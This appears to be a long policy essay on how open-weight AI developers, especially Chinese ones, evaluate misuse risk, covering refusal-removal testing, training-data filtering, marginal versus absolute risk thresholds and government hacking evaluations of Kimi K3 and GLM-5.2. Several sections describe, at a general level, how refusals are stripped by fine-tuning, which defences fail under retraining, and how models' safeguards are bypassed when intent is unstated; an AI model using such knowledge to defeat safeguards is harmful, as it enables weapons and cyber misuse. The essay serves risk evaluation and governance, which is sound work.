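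Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This wording seems to set the limit at the best hacking ability anywhere, including in closed models. An open model could be far better at hacking than any other open model and still meet that standard, as long as a closed model was better. A limit based on existing open models would be stricter, and it would compare the new model with what criminals can already download.

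### What Chinese rules require

China's main rules on generative AI are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures apply to both open and closed models, and focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights more than on testing advanced systems for unexpected behaviour. The duties fall on companies that offer a service to the public in China, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all do through their chatbots.

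TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, specifies what content testing involves. It lists 31 risks in five groups, which include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of other people's rights. A provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. In a separate test of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

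These are demanding tests of behaviour, and the second bank discourages a model from refusing everything. But like other refusal tests, they cannot show whether a model is withholding dangerous knowledge or has none.

A model might also fail a safety assessment for discussing a forbidden political subject, which has no bearing on whether it could help with a weapon. General claims that a Chinese model has passed such an assessment therefore call for caution, since the assessment may have had little to do with CBRN or hacking.

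China may be starting to regulate some dangerous capabilities more directly. The week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find security flaws. The Indian Express reports that the draft, which was still open for public comment, cites the risk to critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems.

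Anyone abroad can download open weights, so these controls could greatly affect Chinese developers if the final rules treat publication as an export. A general-purpose model that can find software flaws is not obviously a flaw-finding tool, so the law would need to define the difference. Developers would then need hacking scores for their models to know whether the controls covered them.

### Voluntary frameworks

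China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and China's cyber-emergency centre published in September 2025, goes further than the content rules. It lists the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a danger of AI. It also recognises that open models can spread faults to products built on them and make misuse easier. But it is guidance and sets no test score above which a developer should keep its weights private.

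In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is closer to the policies of American developers. Under it, a developer should define two limits for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, the developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, it should add safeguards and control how people use the model. Above the red line, it should suspend development or deployment.

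The middle zone is difficult for open-weight developers because they give up control over how a model is used when they release it. In effect, a model in this zone would need safeguards that survive retraining, or the developer would have to keep it on its own servers. Concordia AI and Z.AI addressed this problem in their 2026 framework (Tse et al.), which calls for tougher tests and lower thresholds for open weights.

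DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not co-write either framework. Moonshot's launch post and model card for K3 do not report the model's results against yellow or red lines. DeepSeek and Alibaba did join 15 other Chinese companies, 17 in all, in signing safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in December 2024. Signatories promised to red-team their models and to be more open about safety measures. These promises are broad, and a company can keep them without publishing any scores for hazardous biology or hacking.

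Some testing may also go unpublished. In September 2025, the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for "frontier risks", including the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek had not published the results. One unnamed source is weak evidence, and the report doesn't show whether the company removed refusals or trained the models to attack. But it is a good reason not to assume that DeepSeek ran no dangerous-capability tests just because its papers contain none.

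### How the developers explain their approach

Moonshot makes the most explicit case for open weights, arguing that they help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is reasonable, because a hospital or small manufacturer may be unable to send its code to a foreign company's servers. But the same ability to find flaws also helps attackers. Whether it helps defenders more depends partly on how quickly they can repair the flaws, and old, neglected systems are often the slowest to repair.

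In the K3 model card, Moonshot says the release makes frontier intelligence available for "research, deployment, and further innovation". TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes licence terms that are mainly commercial. Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above a certain size must display its branding. These terms could give Moonshot some contact with the biggest hosts, but they do little to stop an attacker who runs a private copy.

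DeepSeek argues in the *Nature* paper that sharing models openly spreads advanced technology but creates a risk of misuse. It advises anyone building a service on its open models to add risk controls comparable to its own. This leaves much of the responsibility for everyday safety to the businesses that deploy the model, which makes sense for a public chatbot but not for an attacker's private copy.

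The Qwen2 report says that open weights speed up research and applications, and that building safe and responsible models is crucial for reducing misuse. It presents its refusal results in support of that aim.

None of these statements explains why a developer would test refusals but not an anti-refusal version. DeepSeek's introduction to V4 covers efficiency, long documents and performance, and doesn't discuss misuse. Moonshot doesn't explain the lack of misuse results in the K3 post or card, though its later work on K3.1 Pro suggests that it doesn't consider the subject unimportant.

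### Exceptions among other developers

Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has publicly gone further by signing the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 and, by its own account, releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release is easier to judge when the developer also publishes the scores it relied on to approve the model.

Some developers outside China also publish little. Özcan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the French company Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, without further capability testing, and Google gives no CBRN or hacking scores for Gemma 4. By contrast, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, devotes about ten pages to safety. It has separate sections on chat and agents, the two settings in which people most often use Kimi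 and DeepSeek models.

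## Whether testing the released model is enough

Meta and Google mostly test the model that people will download, while OpenAI tested what an attacker could turn its model into. The extra work is worth doing only if it reveals dangers that simpler tests miss. Whether it does depends on which simpler test the developer would otherwise run and whether the model already has the dangerous knowledge.

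### Measuring what refusals hide

Dombrowski and colleagues, of FAR.AI, built the Safety Gap Toolkit to measure how much dangerous ability a model's refusals conceal. Ideally they would have given each model realistic hazardous requests and compared its answers with those of experts. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself create a security risk. They used two substitutes instead and multiplied the results:

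effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. Compliance is the share of a separate set of 1,111 openly dangerous requests that the model tries to fulfil. The safety gap is the difference between the model's scores with and without its safeguards.

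Suppose a model answers 60% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is the product of the two, 3%. After losing its safeguards, it answers 58% correctly and complies with 98%, so its effective dangerous capability is about 57%, 19 times as high as before, despite the slight drop in accuracy.

The Llama 3 models followed this pattern in biology. Removing their safeguards raised compliance with the dangerous requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%. It barely changed their accuracy, which rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model.

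As released, almost all the models had an effective dangerous capability below 5%, whatever their size. If the smallest and largest models both complied 95% of the time, the smallest would score about 52% and the largest about 81%, a difference that can't be seen in the released models' scores.

Llama 3.3 70B was the exception because it complied much more often than the others even with its safeguards in place, which made its safety gap smaller. A small gap can therefore mean that the safeguards were weak to begin with, so the score without them is a better guide to what an attacker would get from the model.

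Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that testing open models with their safeguards intact underestimates the risk, but their data suggest a narrower conclusion. Models rarely refuse WMDP questions, because the questions are harmless, and the toolkit takes the answer the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would have refused. The unmodified 405-billion-parameter model therefore scored about as well as the altered one, so its developer could have measured its knowledge without removing the safeguards.

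When a developer tests the released model, refusal counts and openly hazardous questions give misleading results. Knowledge tests made of harmless questions are much more accurate, which is a point in favour of assessing a model as released.

### Lost refusals and added skill

An attacker can raise the score by removing refusals or by teaching the model something new. If A and C are accuracy and compliance before the attack, and A′ and C′ are the same measures afterwards, the total gain splits into two parts:

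A′C′ − AC = A(C′ − C) + C′(A′ − A)

The first part is the gain from lost refusals and the second is the gain from added skill. In the invented example, lost refusals add 55.8 points (60% of 93), and the small drop in accuracy subtracts 2.

This measure almost guarantees that lost refusals will look important, because accuracy cannot rise above 100%. A model that starts at 60% can gain at most about 39 points from extra skill. At the compliance rates in the example, lost refusals must contribute more than extra skill for any model that starts above about 51%, as all the Llama models did. Dombrowski and colleagues also did not try to teach the models hazardous skills, so their results can't show how much such training would add on a harder test.

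Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate what a model knows. Random guessing gets 25% on WMDP's four-option biology questions, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. A model that used only this strategy and complied 98% of the time would have an effective dangerous capability of 45%. Changes in score are therefore more informative than the scores themselves. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only a proxy, and that it may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

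The best direct evidence still comes from gpt-oss. Its biology gains came mostly from removing refusals and adding a web browser, and its hacking scores hardly changed. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Removing refusals seems to add more than specialist training when a model already knows the subject well, but the evidence that specialist training adds little comes mainly from one heavily trained model.

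If that pattern holds more widely, a developer can measure most of a model's worst-case capability by making a version that doesn't refuse requests, giving it a browser and running the usual dangerous-capability evaluations. This costs far less than full adversarial fine-tuning because it requires no specialist training data.

### When the cheaper test fails

Removing refusals from a copy of the model can damage it, making it look safer than the original. Some of the methods that Dombrowski and colleagues tried lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, so a developer that checked only that measure would have missed the damage.

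Testing the released model can also miss ability that a little more training would bring out. Casper and colleagues point to research in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised models' performance well above the advertised level. A developer that has trained its model less heavily than OpenAI trained gpt-oss has more reason to check for such untapped ability.

Testing fails most seriously when the model never learned the hazardous material. A version of such a model modified not to refuse will answer, but incorrectly. Its low score is accurate at the time of the test, but an attacker may later be able to teach it the missing material.

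### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford studied how hard that teaching would be. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without material related to biological threats.

The filter first searched each document for suspicious terms. In the strictest version, the team dropped every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. In another version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored some. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The filtered models did much worse on hazardous biology, and the team saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

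The team then attacked the models by training them on scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Defences added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such defence, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless text, though such fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

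This is strong evidence that filtering can make a lasting difference, but the attack was small compared with what OpenAI's assumed attacker could afford. It took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 processors, which would cost about $70 at the $2 an hour used earlier for the cheaper H100. An attacker with a million dollars could pay for thousands of such runs. The attack also used only 300 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train each model.

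O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms. They think getting good training data could be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power. WMDP and its accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to create. Genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble, but nobody yet knows how much effort an attacker would need to build an effective dataset.

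The results of these experiments also may not hold for larger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 200 times as many parameters as the models tested, which handled only text and were not competitive with other open models of their size. A larger model may learn more from the hazardous documents that a filter misses, so it might need stricter filtering.

### What filtering does not cover

Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but an attacker can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

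How much this matters is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool may offer little uplift, because a person could use the same tool without the model. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding specialist answers online, and models with specialist knowledge may have the same advantage. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant than an unfiltered one, even with the same search tool. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

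Filtering is also poor at changing how a model behaves. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made their models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A developer that filters its data therefore still needs to train the model to refuse harmful requests from ordinary users.

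How well filtering works also varies by subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field seems to work better than filtering out a niche topic. They leave open whether filtering works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro left most of the model's hacking ability in place, which is consistent with that doubt.

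OpenAI's milder filtering made no clear difference to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of the method matter. They add that comparisons are hard because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

### What a filtered model's test must show

When filtering succeeds, a developer needs a different test. The table adds a second model to the earlier invented example, one that learned almost nothing about the hazardous field. Each cell is accuracy multiplied by compliance.

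| Training data | As released | Without refusals | After specialist training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60% × 5% = 3% | 58% × 98% = 57% | 65% × 98% = 64% |
| Filtered | 28% × 5% = 1% | 28% × 98% = 27% | 50% × 98% = 49% |

For the unfiltered model, testing the anti-refusal version reveals most of the worst case. The filtered model scores 27% without its refusals, barely more than the 25% or so it would get by guessing, so nearly all of its possible danger comes from what an attacker could teach it. The 50% score after retraining is an assumption, and developers would have to try retraining the model to learn whether the true figure was 30% or 60%.

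Better filtering of training data makes a model safer, but it also makes adversarial fine-tuning more necessary as a test. The developer of a filtered model would need to publish how the model's score rises with more fine-tuning and better data, since a single low score doesn't show how easily someone could raise it. The developer would also need to test the model when it is given relevant documents, and then combine this with fine-tuning, because that combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

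### Two sets of recommendations

Casper and colleagues say that assessing the real risks of open weights requires testing altered models. They examined the documents for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organisation, and found such testing reported only for gpt-oss. They stress that "no mention" in a document does not mean the developer did nothing.

Researchers also explain why a developer can't simply adopt a standard test. A safeguard may resist one way of altering the model but fail against another, and small changes in an attacker's training settings can affect the result. Testing every possibility would take too many resources, and researchers don't yet know which attacks they can safely leave out. They also disagree on whether to measure attacks in training steps, tokens, computing power or human effort. A narrow standard test could encourage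 developers to build superficial safeguards that pass it.

Tse and colleagues also call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. They want developers to start earlier, by estimating the likely safety gap when they choose a model's size, and to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, tools or form of release.

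Under their rule, a developer should fully release a model only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the original model and for versions that others might make from it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. If the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. A refusal rate alone could never be enough to meet this rule, and capability tests of the released model would be enough only if the developer had good reason to think that further training would add little capability.

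Few developers seem to meet standards of this kind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four evaluation practices for the particular risks of open weights. One family followed all four, and most followed none.

### When a weak model deserves less testing

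The main objection to testing every model for worst-case misuse is that a small, weak model doesn't justify the expense. Tse and colleagues accept this objection. Their framework covers only models near the frontier in hazardous fields, and they recommend simplified evaluation for releases well below the frontier. Otherwise, a university might have to hire biosecurity experts before publishing a small translation model.

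*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) gives a general principle for how much testing a regulator should demand. An evaluation must be informative enough for its purpose, and if two are equally effective, the less burdensome one is preferable. The paper recommends that researchers document the burden and effectiveness of their tests so that regulators can compare them.

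The Llama results support lighter testing of the smallest model. It scored 55% in biology, not far above the 46% that comes from always picking the longest answer, so months of specialist work on it would probably teach its developer little. The largest model scored 85%, which is a good reason to test it further.

But the principle only justifies a cheaper test if it works about as well as the full one. Counting refusals doesn't work as well for any model with substantial hazardous knowledge. If a model had unfiltered data and thorough general training, testing a version trained not to refuse and given a browser probably works about as well, as long as its scores are well below the developer's threshold. The developer should run the full test if the scores are close to the threshold, or if its case for release depends on the model lacking hazardous knowledge.

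Parameter count is a poor guide to which models are weak, since the compact Muse Glimmer beat the much larger Llama 4 Maverick on most of Meta's biology and chemistry tests. Scores in the hazardous fields are a better guide and take relatively few resources to produce. However, Google gives none for Gemma 4 in biology or hacking, and Meta inferred Glimmer's cyber rating from another model.

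## Whether comparison with existing models is the right yardstick

A developer that knows the worst its model could do still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. It can compare the model's absolute risk with a fixed limit, or consider its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond models that are already available. Release of gpt-oss was justified on both measures. The two measures lead to different decisions when a model is over the limit but similar ones are already public.

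Developers may soon face that situation, if they don't already. In Meta's tests of hazardous chemistry and biology, the strongest open-weight model did about as well as Muse Spark, which Meta rated high risk before safeguards. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

### The case for marginal risk

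Suppose a developer has built a model that could help a novice make a weapon, and an equally capable model has been on Hugging Face for months. If the developer keeps its model private, an attacker will use the other one, so nobody is safer and honest users lose a useful tool. Tse and colleagues list some people who benefit from open weights, such as security teams that hunt for flaws on their own computers and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect. They accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

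The argument is stronger when the existing model is open. The danger from a closed model may fall as its owner improves the safeguards, but the danger from an open one may never go away, however long a developer waits.

Marginal risk is also generally easier to measure, as researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. A developer can run two models on the same tests and compare the scores. To estimate absolute risk, it would have to know how many people will attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm a success would do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) tried to derive a common numerical limit for biological weapons from these quantities and found too little evidence to set one. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own policy, writing in April 2026 that it was hard to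 be confident whether a model passes the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

But the case for measuring marginal risk assumes that the new model adds no risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. For example, accidents such as harmful health advice probably increase with the number of users, even if the new model is no worse than the old one.

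### How small steps cross a threshold

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that a series of acceptable releases can have an unacceptable result. In a hypothetical example, models that score 80 or more on a test are too dangerous to publish, the best open model scores 50, and developers may release a model that beats the best existing one by up to 5 points. If each of the next eight releases scores 4 points higher than the one before, all eight are allowed, even though the eighth scores 82, and the rule would then allow a model that scores 87.

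A stricter rule would only delay this. If B is the best score at the start, T is the threshold and each release adds d points, the number of releases it takes to reach the threshold is

n = (T − B) / d

With steps of 4 points, n is 7.5, so the eighth release crosses the threshold. With steps of 1 point, the thirtieth release reaches it.

A defender of marginal risk could reply that the developers in this example should have measured harm instead of test scores. If novices start to succeed at a score of around 80, the step from 78 to 82 adds far more harm than the step from 50 to 54, and a developer that measured harm would have stopped at 78. That is fair in principle, but developers have test scores, and nobody knows how to convert them reliably into harm. Measuring harm also doesn't help if the danger grows gradually, because no single step stands out.

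Wallace and colleagues raised this problem in their own study of gpt-oss, writing that developers should also consider absolute risk because a series of open releases could reach High or even Critical capability "even without any clear step change improvements". Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's framework. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with older safety-critical industries, most of which use a stable baseline to judge whether a system is acceptably safe. AI companies increasingly use moving baselines, and they don't all use the same one.

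The moving baseline causes the problem in the example. If developers had compared every release with the original score of 50, the limit would have stayed at 55, and the second model, at 58, would have failed. A marginal rule with a fixed baseline is in effect an absolute threshold. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a similar distinction between a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline applies.

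### How one careless release affects everyone else

At the start of the example, the best open model scores 50. A developer tests its new model with the refusals intact, gets 54 and publishes the weights. Someone then removes the refusals, gives the model a browser and gets 70.

The next developer, which is more careful, fine-tunes its own model adversarially and finds a worst-case score of 73. Before the careless release, that would have been 23 points above the best open model, and the developer would have kept the weights private. Now it is only 3 points above, so the model passes. The developer measured its own model accurately, but it can release the weights only because a less careful rival raised the baseline.

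The careful developer may be right that its release adds little, since most of the damage came from the earlier release. Comparing a release with existing models therefore protects the public only if every developer capable of raising the baseline tests its models properly. Google DeepMind similarly says in its safety framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, that its measures reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

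The rule also rewards waiting, because a developer whose model fails today can release it once a rival has published something similar. Two developers with equally dangerous models could justify their releases by pointing to each other's plans, although neither model would be public if both held back. Özcan and colleagues want decisions about openness to rest on demonstrated safety and the context of the release, not on precedent.

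### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

In 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. By 2026, Kimi K3 had become an important comparison. Meta used it to assess Muse Glimmer, and Reflection used it to assess Beam. Thinking Machines also judged Inkling mainly by marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models.

Meta and Reflection therefore measured the risk their models added against a baseline set by Moonshot, which has published little about how it decided K3 was safe to release.

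The baseline has also risen a lot. In OpenAI's 2025 study, no model completed even the easy simulated networks without hints. A year later, TechInformed reported that K3 had completed a simulated network attack. The networks were different, so the two results don't measure progress exactly, but a model that would have seemed alarming compared with R1-0528 could seem ordinary if K3 is the baseline.

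Comparing models only with each other can also hide how capable they all are. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that on OpenAI's test of tacit biological knowledge, the best open and closed models of 2025 were already within five percentage points of the estimated expert score. The small gaps between the leading models are reassuring about marginal risk, but scores this close to the expert level are less reassuring about absolute risk.

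### Two faults in the comparison

The first mistake is comparing a fine-tuned version of the developer's own model with rivals that have not been fine-tuned. Suppose the developer's model scores 68 after adversarial fine-tuning, while the best rival scores 62 as published but would reach 69 after the same treatment. The new model appears to be 6 points ahead when it would be 1 point behind in an equal comparison. The 7-point error is the amount that fine-tuning would have added to the rival's score.

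OpenAI's gpt-oss comparison had this fault, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. They partly corrected for it by also testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool apparently based on DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. This test gave them some idea of how much better a rival open model could do with a browser and perhaps extra training.

This fault makes the existing danger look smaller than it is, although it also makes a developer more cautious about its own release. If the threshold in the example were 65, the rival model would already exceed it in the hands of an attacker, but the published comparison would show it safely below.

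The best comparison fine-tunes both the new model and the existing one, because one may improve more than the other when an attacker retrains it. Testing both without modification would miss that difference. OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model in its comparison, but a developer could learn a lot by fine-tuning the strongest one.

Comparisons with closed models can err in the opposite direction, underestimating what an open release adds, if the developer assumes criminals can already get everything a closed model can do. Wallace and colleagues used an anti-refusal version of o3 to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. Real attackers would probably get less, because they have to work around o3's refusals and OpenAI's monitoring.

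A comparison with existing models is also flawed if it ignores how easy each model is to obtain, run and modify. The gpt-oss study had this flaw because it measured marginal risk by test scores alone. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models require so much computing power and expertise that the risk of malicious use is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. A small model can therefore add risk even if a larger one scores higher on every test.

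Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm a success would cause. Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack with a large model and 2% succeed, which makes 0.4 successful attacks a year. A smaller model is half as useful, so only 1% of attempts with it succeed, but 100 people a year who could not run the large model try it. The smaller model therefore adds one successful attack a year, more than twice as many as the large one.

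These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues include a multiplier for the form of release, which is 1 for public access through a company's servers and can be higher for open weights because people can copy and alter them. But the researchers describe their multipliers for cyberattacks as their own assumptions, which someone would need to replace with measurements. Until then, a developer can at least report the hardware and skill its model requires alongside its test scores. Meta's comparison of Glimmer with Kimi K3 would look less reassuring if it included this information, since Glimmer can run on a gaming computer.

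### What the published thresholds commit companies to

The table compares three companies' thresholds for help with weapons, as Anterola and colleagues quote them, with the criteria Amazon's Nova team used in a study of non-experts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes that study.

| Company | Who would get help | Baseline | Harm |
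|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Novices with basic technical training | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind (CBRN uplift level 1) | People with low to medium resources | None in the quoted threshold | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic (lower threshold) | People with basic technical backgrounds | None in the quoted threshold | Chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
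| Amazon (study criteria) | Non-experts with minimal scientific training | Search engines, published literature and online forums | CBRN attacks with at least 100 casualties |

The companies have similar attackers in mind but set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while Amazon's minimum is 100 casualties. Both compare the help a model gives an attacker with what the attacker could do without rival AI models, so a new release by DeepSeek or Moonshot would not make their tests easier to pass. Amazon's approach shows that companies can measure uplift without using a competitor as the baseline. Gupta and colleagues compared people who had a model with people who had only a search engine, and confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

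None of the four specifies a level at which a company would withhold weights regardless of what its rivals had released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close in practice, because it requires a model rated High to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. Against malicious users, it suggests robust refusals, monitoring and restricting access to trusted people. None of these would reliably protect open weights, so a High model would probably fail this requirement unless OpenAI developed safeguards that survive retraining.

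However, the framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Critics objected to this clause when OpenAI introduced it, according to Fortune (2025).

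The condition about overall risk is a marginal test, so each in a series of small adjustments could pass it. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a stronger limit. If the rival has published its weights, OpenAI could easily meet this requirement with a monitored, closed model but would struggle with another open one. These terms may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

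Meta requires effective safeguards for high-risk models. That rule should likewise keep such a model's weights private unless the safeguards work without Meta's servers. But Meta also cited stronger open models when it assessed Glimmer, so a rival's release can still influence its judgement.

Tse and colleagues propose the clearest rule. A developer suspends an open release whenever the model crosses a red line, with no exception for lines a rival's model has already crossed. They use comparisons with closed models mainly to decide how much testing a release needs. They also want developers to review regularly whether the cumulative rise in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release.

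Even this limit can move, because Tse and colleagues account for how well society can withstand an attack. For instance, if companies that make synthetic DNA screened every order, a model that was too dangerous to publish last year might be acceptable this year. Such screening is a better reason to raise the limit than a competitor's release, because it makes an attack harder to carry out.

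## Whether outside evaluators can do the testing instead

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so a model can be tested thoroughly even if its developer publishes little about misuse. For several Chinese models, most of the public evidence about dangerous abilities comes from government institutes, non-profits, academics and competitors. If outsiders tested early and thoroughly enough, the gaps in Moonshot's or Z.AI's documents would matter much less.

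### What government institutes have measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the US government. In 2025 it evaluated three DeepSeek models and then Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November that year. It compared all four on two hacking benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued software flaws, DeepSeek's R1 scored 26.7%, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 36.7% and K2 Thinking scored 50.5%. OpenAI's open gpt-oss scored 42.2% and its closed GPT-5 scored 65.6%. On Cybench, K2 Thinking and V3.1 both scored 40%, below gpt-oss at 49.5%.

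The two benchmarks therefore give different answers about whether K2 Thinking was better at hacking than gpt-oss. A developer that wanted to show a small marginal risk could pick whichever benchmark supported that, which is a good reason to use several tests and have someone other than the developer choose them.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is broader and includes tests of safeguards. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.AI released it in June 2026, and Z.AI had reported no results of its own for hacking or safeguards. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, even when the testers added public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that stated no bad intent but required it to build a working attack on a software flaw over as many as 300 turns. It never refused, so its safeguards would do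 little to stop an attacker who doesn't state a malicious purpose.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly assessed Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The table also includes an average for the leading American models, taken from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading American models (closed) |
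|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to the most severe level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can and earns credit for each milestone it reaches, including early ones such as crashing the program. K3's 32% is the share of milestones it reached, and it never reached the last one, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

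The network attack takes place on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven out of ten. Because ten attempts is a small sample, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it were 10% and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

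The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The test range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so making 22 attempts without being caught would be much harder at a real company. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work.

### How far open models trail in hacking

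AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also measures the gap between open and closed models in months, by matching each open model with a closed one that performs about equally well and counting the time between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that leading open models trail by four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months.

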